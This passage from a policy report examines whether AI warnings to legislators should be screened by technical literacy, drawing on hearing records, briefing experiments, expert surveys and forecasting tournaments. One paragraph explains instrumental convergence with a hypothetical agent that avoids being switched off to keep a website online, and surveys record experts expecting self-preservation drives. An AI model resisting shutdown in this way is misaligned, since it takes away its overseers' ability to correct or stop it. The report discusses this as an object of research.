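The appendix to Leach's paper lists all 21 people who testified, though Leach at one point counts ten of sixteen as representing the industry and writes that participants "overwhelmingly" did. Eight of the 21 (38 percent) worked only for technology companies. Adding three who combined industry with academic or ethics work makes 52 percent, and adding two with past industry ties makes 62 percent. Those two, Helen Toner and William Saunders, had left OpenAI and were critical of it, so they hardly spoke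 for the industry. The other eight were four academics, three people from the media business, and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

A test of technical literacy would have raised the industry's share. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the only technical expert on the list for whom Leach identifies no current or past industry tie. Leach cites Nathan Schneider's related argument that if people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, the companies that build it gain undue influence over the rules.

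According to Leach, senators took up the industry's claims that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that the United States should regulate lightly so that American companies and values prevail over China's.

Qualifications sometimes disappeared between hearings. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without saying that it was still only a hope. He was speaking in passing, and he also mentioned screening X-rays, which AI could already do.

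Shared language doesn't prove that witnesses influenced senators, and in two of Leach's examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie in the bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese AI with open societies at the first hearing, and the executive Leach quotes on China's approach to regulation didn't testify until the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from lobbyists or the press, or come up with them on their own.

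Senators who accepted an industry claim did not always become passive. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, which Leach treats as a sign that he thought AI inevitable, but which was also a reasonable political forecast. He went on to sponsor the frontier AI bill with Senator Josh Hawley.

Leach is skeptical of AI, and this affects which beliefs count as misunderstandings. Leach argues that AI models copy instead of learning and that the technology will never live up to the hype. The best models' strong results on the British government's chemistry and biology tests are hard to reconcile with that view. Leach also gives examples of each theme but no counts, so readers cannot tell how often senators repeated or challenged a claim.

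### Sixty years of witnesses

The six AI hearings were unusual in that no federal official testified and about half the witnesses came from technology or media businesses. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25 percent of them, businesses and their trade associations about 17 percent, think tanks and universities 8 percent, and private citizens without an organization just under 3 percent.

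Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical each group's testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and with requests for information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used such words most, and citizens and religious groups used them least. But the gap was small. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used roughly 32 more of these words than a citizen. The count also doesn't show whether what witnesses say is true, and judging literacy by vocabulary has the same problem.

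Committees invited relatively more officials and researchers to hearings with no bill attached, and turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups once they had a bill. These groups' reactions help members judge whether the bill can pass. An expert who wants to correct a premise is therefore more likely to be heard before anyone has drafted the bill.

Party interests mattered too. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses at House hearings on legislation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by 2 points. The officials worked for the other party's president but were no less expert than before. The drop was concentrated in subjects that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches.

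Committees also seem to need some expertise of their own to find experts. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24 percent relative to the trend in other committees. The same reform also cut committee staff, so the closure may not explain all of the drop.

These records show whom committees chose to hear in public. They leave out private meetings and cannot show whether testimony changed a member's mind.

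### Two parties and two sets of papers

Legislators who want to rely on science must still choose which science to use. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from clearly ideological think tanks. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

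The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers appeared in documents from both, about half of what Furnas and colleagues would have expected if party made no difference. Some of this gap arises because the parties work on different subjects, but it persisted when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank had both written about the minimum wage, but they shared only one of the 62 papers they cited. The left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains from an increase, while the right-leaning one cited research almost entirely on jobs and the supply of labor.

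Both think tanks could have cited their papers accurately. A legislator who checked only whether each report was based on real research would have approved both, but would still have missed half the question if they had read only one.

Furnas and colleagues surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in or around government about their trust in scientists. Among Democrats, 96 percent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. Republicans' lower trust may explain some of the difference in citations. But scientists lean Democratic and may do more research on questions Democrats care about, which would leave Republicans with less to cite.

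A citation can be added after a decision is made, without having influenced it. The data also combine all subjects, with no separate results for AI, on which the parties have so far divided less clearly than on the minimum wage.

### Whether the public gets through

If legislators listened only to experts, public interest in AI would have little effect on them. The political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million public posts that used the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He estimated how many more posts members of Congress wrote in weeks when the public posted more, allowing for how much each group's posting carried over from one week to the next. The table shows his estimates for a rise of one standard deviation in public posts, a fairly large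 weekly swing.

| Subject of the posts | Congress's weekly average | Extra posts by Congress | Increase | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics and social effects | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less effect on the public, at about 2 percent. Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI only when the public discusses AI in general or its economic side.

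The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. Members of Congress wrote only 413 posts about AI ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Something did shift their attention, because ethics went from almost none of their AI posts to about half, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8. News coverage may have mattered more, or events the study didn't measure. Such events could also have influenced Congress and the public at the same time, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause. The study's "public" was also limited to people who used a hashtag, and they posted about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics. The data cover a period when Congress as a whole wrote fewer than seven posts a week on AI, and they end three years before ChatGPT.

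Governments that ask for the public's views on AI get few replies. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three official requests for comment. Australia received 510 submissions in 2023. In 2024, the United States received 326 and Colombia 73.

The way officials asked for comments helped determine who answered. Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week, and academics sent 57.5 percent of the replies. The US request, on whether companies should publish their models' weights, contained 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Commenters didn't have to prove technical literacy, but a form like that discourages people who don't already follow the subject. Even so, individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments.

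Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the comments changed anything. Colombia published its final plan six days after the deadline and kept the draft's structure, though the ministry told them it had included relevant suggestions. They concluded that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which also held a town hall and roundtables, replied to particular submissions, and set up a temporary expert group that commenters had asked for.

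Published documents are an imperfect guide to what officials did with a comment. In the American case, anonymous commenters strongly favored open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. As with Britain's debate on genetically modified crops, this does not show that the agency made its decision because of the comments. All three requests also came from unelected government agencies, which may treat the public differently from legislators.

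### Stories and fact sheets

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each received one of six messages, chosen at random, and all six messages included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

The messages differed in format and emphasis. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Some stressed economic and geopolitical matters, while others stressed social and ethical ones. A control message only described the think tank and linked to its website.

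Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged 30 percent more than those who received the control message. Expert information did about equally well. Messages about economics and messages about ethics did equally well in both parties.

The 30 percent is a relative increase. For example, if 10 percent of legislators had engaged with the control message, 13 percent would have engaged with a story.

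Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage, which suggests that the emails reached people who still had something to learn. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than those with few resources, so a group that relies on email will have the most trouble reaching the legislatures with the least information.

Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "at least as persuasive as expert information," but clicks don't measure persuasion. A legislator may click on a surprising headline and then disbelieve the linked material. An aide may click without mentioning it to anyone. Some email systems open links automatically to check them for viruses, though this should happen about equally often for every message. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but attendance doesn't show whether the legislator later sponsored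 a bill or whether the bill was any good.

The result still counts against the idea that legislators respond to AI only when experts explain it. It is weaker evidence about whether they screen speakers by technical literacy, because every message came from the same think tank. A legislator who clicked on the story of Robert Williams may have trusted it because an expert organization had sent it. To test for screening, researchers would have to send the same message from different people, for instance from Williams to half the legislators and from an engineer to the other half.

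### From a briefing to a bill

A few experiments have measured more than whether officials click. In Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), a staff member of the Veterans Caucus in one state legislature gave legislators one-on-one briefings, technical and nonpartisan, on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it.

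One briefing criticized the bill it covered, which had a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is the closest example in these studies to an expert correction, and it is consistent with what happened to website blocking in the Stop Online Piracy Act. But it concerned only one bill, and the staff member criticized a text in private, whereas the researchers who corrected Senator Murphy publicly criticized something he had said.

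Briefings had their largest effects when the person giving them and the legislator were similar. They also polarized legislators, because they won over those already inclined to support a bill but not those inclined to oppose it. The bills concerned veterans' issues, which attract little partisan anger, so the split might be wider on a more contentious subject.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration connects members of Congress with researchers who summarize the evidence on children and families. Max Crowley and Taylor Scott, the Penn State professors who run it, think it could also create more common ground between the parties. Crowley and colleagues found in a randomized trial published in 2021 that offices in the program used research more in the bills they introduced. Congressional staff evidently wanted the help, since ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 separate requests for evidence,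 according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024). However, the people who ran the trial also ran the program, and a bill that mentions research may still be a bad bill.

The best evidence that information can change policy itself comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited a random half of them to a 45-minute talk. The talk presented research showing that towns collect more tax if they send taxpayers reminder letters. Of the invited mayors, 38 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town was sending the letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who stayed away, the increase was about 4 points.

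Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without winning a vote. A law on frontier models has none of these advantages. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without the research might have worked just as well.

In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, bid for the results of studies on early childhood programs. They gave up prize-draw tickets worth about $36 on average and bid more for studies with larger samples. This is some evidence that politicians without research training can tell stronger studies from weaker ones. Most changed their estimates after seeing a result, but about a quarter did not.

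### Evidence that meets a settled view

The Brazilian officials showed little sign of favoring results that confirmed their existing views, but Danish politicians were much more biased. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 of them figures on the performance of public services and asked which provider had done better. The politicians tended to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their views on public and private provision. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to reduce this tendency, but it made the politicians rely on their views even more.

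Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern in all three cases the team tried, and largely the same pattern among ordinary voters. But *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians resisted attempts to reduce such bias more than the general public did. Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, still expect evidence to matter in the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible enough to win elections if they denied clear evidence for years.

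The difference between Brazil and Denmark probably comes largely from the subject. Whether public or private providers should run services is one of the oldest disputes between left and right, so the Danish politicians already had a side. The Brazilian mayors had no party position to defend on tax letters. AI was also less partisan in 2021, and Schiff and Schiff found the same response in both parties. If AI becomes a partisan issue, legislators will probably handle evidence about it more as the Danish politicians did, and an expert's correction will persuade mainly those who already agreed.

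The hearing records and the experiments are most consistent in showing that politicians with access to expertise use it selectively. Committees invited fewer officials who worked for the other party's president, the two parties cited different papers, and briefings won over the legislators who were already sympathetic. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that people without technical standing can get legislators' attention, though the records indicate that they seldom testify.

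### A test of public correction

None of these studies measured what happens after an expert publicly corrects a lawmaker. A direct experiment would be hard to justify because it would expose randomly chosen politicians to ridicule. Researchers could instead vary what other legislators hear about a past correction. If public correction discourages people from speaking about AI, most of those discouraged will be onlookers.

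The researchers would work with a nonpartisan group that already sends news about AI to state legislators. They would choose a real case like Murphy's, in which a lawmaker gave a warning, made a technical mistake, and received both polite and mocking replies. Each legislator would receive one of four accurate accounts of the case, chosen at random.

| Version | What the legislator reads |
|---|---|
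| Warning only | The main point of the warning, without the mistake |
| Polite correction | The warning, the mistake and a civil correction |
| Mocking correction | The same, but with the ridicule |
| Correction with repair | The civil correction, plus an expert's account of which parts of the warning still stand |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the correction. Comparing the second and third would show whether tone matters, and the fourth would show whether experts can avoid doing harm by saying what the lawmaker got right. The researchers would record who signed up for a briefing on AI, then use public records to count each legislator's statements, bills and votes on AI over the next session. They would include legislators who said nothing.

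Even with every state legislator taking part, the experiment could miss a modest effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 10 percent of legislators would otherwise sponsor an AI bill, the researchers could reliably detect a drop to 7.4 percent, or about a quarter fewer sponsors, with about 1,825 legislators in each group. But if only a third of the legislators read the email, the drop among those who did would have to be three times as large to be detectable, which is hard to believe. It would be better to deliver the accounts in person, as the staff member did in Zelizer's experiment, or to settle for sign-ups as the main measure.

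A second experiment could study the lawmakers who made the mistakes. Researchers would monitor lawmakers' public statements about AI, and independent experts would agree on which ones were wrong. The researchers would then choose at random whether to send the lawmaker a private note, post a civil public reply, or wait a few months before doing either. They could check whether the lawmaker repeated the error and kept working on AI. But mistakes that clear are not very common, which would limit the sample. If each group had 100 lawmakers and 50 percent would normally speak about AI again, the researchers could reliably detect a fall only if that share dropped to about 31 percent or lower.

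Both experiments would mainly measure engagement. To assess policy quality, the researchers would also need reviewers who didn't know which group each sponsor had been in to judge whether the resulting bills' premises were true and their definitions fit the harm.

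## Whether technical knowledge makes people better judges of AI risk

Experiments on whether legislators respond to experts can't show whether they should. Hearing only technically literate speakers helps a committee only if those speakers judge AI risk better than the people it turns away. Surveys of AI experts and records of their forecasts offer some evidence on this, though the forecasts scored so far extend only a few years ahead.

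### An argument that many AI experts had not met

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked the experts how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks.

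One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website online. The agent can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. An agent whose goal was to sell shoes would have the same reason, and both agents would do better with more money and computing power. Instrumental convergence is a central argument for expecting advanced models to resist being shut down. The argument assumes that the model pursues a goal consistently and can foresee a shutdown, so someone who expects future AI to have no goals of its own can understand the argument and still reject it.

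Only 21 percent of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Just 2 percent knew as little about logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Most of these experts would pass any reasonable test of technical literacy without knowing one of the main arguments they might be asked to judge.

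Their opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The clusters overlapped a good deal. Of the experts, 77 percent (the paper's abstract says 78 percent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated.

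The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. One such concept is scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among experts who knew the concept, 15 percent thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the cause could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the terms.

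The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The few AI safety researchers in the sample, probably no more than ten, could have produced much of the correlation, since they knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

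Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on the two explanations. Each expert read one randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI. If experts were calm because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings should have alarmed them. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even so, the result gives a little support to the view that people worry before they learn the arguments.

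About half the experts expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many held something like the idea without knowing its name. The most worried experts knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A committee that chose witnesses by testing their knowledge of machine learning would therefore slightly favor less worried experts, while a test of safety terms would favor more worried ones.

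### What larger surveys add

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that these effects would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. Senior researchers answered much as junior ones did. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, but as with Field's result, cause and effect are unclear.

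In the same survey, 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That may be true, but it doesn't make the risk small. Even if people fear AI for bad reasons, the typical researcher still puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty.

These figures depend a lot on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would reach even odds on tasks, the answer was 17 years away, but it was 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities. Opinions that change this much with the wording are weak evidence, even when they come from people who know a lot about AI.

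Newer surveys ask different questions, so none of them directly updates the 5 percent estimate. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a 2024 University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not chiefly worried about existential risk. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation.

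*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives estimates that look much more alarming, but it counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if everyone carries on as usual.

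Experts also disagree depending on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at frontier labs that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The lab researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more at stake.

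### Experts and everyone else

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 1,013 people who had presented or published at AI conferences with 5,410 American adults, all surveyed in 2024.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
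| AI will mean fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned that AI will give people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The experts were much more hopeful overall, but they were more pessimistic about truck drivers, perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. Their general optimism can't come from knowledge alone, because experts differed widely among themselves. Among the men, 63 percent thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women.

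The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in spring 2026, when it asked its own panel a comparable question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42 percent of the public. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, were the most hopeful group, at 69.8 percent.

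Members of the public who seek out the subject can be far more worried than AI researchers. Before anyone spoke at a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. The audience was self-selected, as are the people who write to Congress about AI.

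In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that, among some 1,500 American adults, those who scored highest on scientific literacy and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change than the rest. They were also the most divided, though they should have agreed most if scientific knowledge led people to the truth about a risk. People with egalitarian values worried more as their scores rose, while people with hierarchical and individualist values worried less. Kahan and colleagues thought that people with stronger reasoning skills used them to defend their own group's position.

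The study concerns people with a fair general knowledge of science, which describes a well-read legislator better than a researcher. Studying AI may make such a legislator more confident without making them more accurate. Climate scientists largely agree with one another, so the study doesn't show that specialists are unreliable.

Knowing more about AI doesn't consistently make people more enthusiastic or more fearful, though some critics of lay warnings assume that people fear AI because they don't understand it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. But willingness to use a product is not a judgment about its dangers, and differences in fear of AI's impact did not explain the result. The experts Pew surveyed,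 by contrast, were keener on AI than the public.

### A forecasting tournament

Surveys only record opinions. FRI designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test them as well. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts, explained them, and worked in teams to try to change one another's minds. FRI paid for accuracy on short-range questions and for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked in time to pay participants, so on long-range questions FRI rewarded people who correctly guessed what other participants would predict.

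Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they were unlikely to be proved wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones.

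The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42 percent of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A more typical group of AI researchers might have given a different figure, though 3 percent is not far from the 5 percent in the 2023 survey.

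By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Averaged over the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

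This is the best evidence in these records that knowing about AI improves forecasts about AI. But it rests on only four questions, and AI did better than people expected on all four, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where the superforecasters were more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

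The superforecasters and the experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who typically did about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This supports screening witnesses, but more by forecasting skill than by technical literacy, since the superforecasters did as well as the experts without specialist knowledge. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a committee has reason to ask a large group rather than rely on one impressive witness.

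### Newer forecasts and their scores

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that computer scientists' forecasts did not differ systematically from those of economists or people who work in industry and policy. If technical literacy gave people a distinctive view of AI's future, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from the others.

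The panel's experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that one of OpenAI's models scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

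*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar award. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The 60 percent forecast was not badly wrong, but few experts who gave it can have expected a solution within about a year.

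Forecasters who follow AI closely can do much better than this over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and worried about catastrophe.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
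| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but much further off on money and public opinion. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They had expected models to give novices little useful help. People who expected AI to overtake humans by 2030 scored about the same as people who thought it would take longer, so one year's results could not show whose view of the future was more accurate.

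### Why good scores on benchmarks do not settle the risk

Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks. New scores come out every few months, so forecasters can check whether their predictions were too optimistic. No one has had that kind of practice predicting AI catastrophes.

Waiting for more evidence would do little to show which group is right. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of surviving to 2100, and AI experts gave it 97 percent. Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and survival would barely distinguish them because the ratio between the two probabilities is only about 1.03. If humanity survives, a legislator who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would end the century only 50.7 percent confident in the superforecasters.

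Judging people by their accuracy about the near future is one alternative, but it assumes that they are also right about the far future. FRI found no significant link between tournament participants' accuracy and how high or low their estimates of existential risk were. Someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately may know little about the other things the risk depends on, such as how companies and governments will behave or whether a model would pursue a harmful goal.

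Benchmarks do have some bearing on the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. An expert who has repeatedly underestimated progress therefore has reason to give the higher figure more weight, though both figures are untested judgments.

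Experts' estimates of smaller disasters are also hard to reconcile. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave each of 18 separate catastrophic risks more than a 10 percent chance by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be above 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, and some, such as rising inequality, would not be single events. Still, a legislator who saw only one of these surveys would get a very different impression from one who saw only the other.

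For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that could settle the argument sooner. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the rest at 0.12 percent. They looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and could be answered by 2030. This is more useful than comparing benchmark records, because the two sides say in advance what a result would mean. A committee could ask its witnesses which results would change their minds.

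### Which parts of a warning expertise improves

Expertise clearly helps people judge one of the four claims in a warning about an escaping model, the claim about how the model works. Researchers could explain why ChatGPT had not decided to learn chemistry, and nothing in these surveys suggests that the public could have explained it equally well. Experts also seem to have some advantage in predicting what models will soon be able to do, though they have usually underestimated it.

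No record shows that technically literate people are better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Their estimates may still be useful, but a legislator cannot use the experts' past accuracy to choose between estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Laypeople's estimates are even less dependable. Grace and colleagues note that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Nobody has shown how much experts' estimates would change under the same test.

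There is even less evidence on judgments of severity. Experts and superforecasters both thought a serious AI accident or attack about twice as likely by 2050 as the public did, but the question combined how likely harm was with how bad it would be, and nobody can score the forecasts yet. The tournament's experts mostly specialized in a technology or a type of threat. None of these studies compared AI engineers' estimates of the damage a failed computer system would do with those of, say, hospital managers.

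What Congress should do is partly a question of values, on which experts and the public hardly differ. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 56 percent of experts and about 60 percent of the public worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts differed more among themselves. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. One university expert said of members at congressional hearings that "they don't understand it at all," but still thought it very important that they regulate AI.

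## Giving legislators technical advice of their own

Members of Congress who do not understand AI could still regulate it well if they had reliable help. A committee could take warnings from anyone and have independent staff check the technical claims, rather than deciding in advance who knows enough to speak. This works better than screening speakers when missing a good warning would do serious harm, as long as the staff can check claims quickly and accurately. Congress once had an office for this kind of work, and some members of both parties want it back.

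### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had nobody of their own to ask about technology. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to tell Congress early about the probable benefits and harms of new technologies. The office started work in 1974 with a budget of $2 million.

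A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The director sat on the board without a vote. From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143, and OTA hired contractors for expertise its employees lacked. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

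A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the minority party. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Staff worked out the questions with contractors and a panel of outside advisers, gathered evidence, consulted groups with a stake in the subject, and sent a draft to outside reviewers. The final report compared options and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued that this approach suited members better than the National Academies' method of agreeing on a recommendation, because many members don't want to be told what to do.

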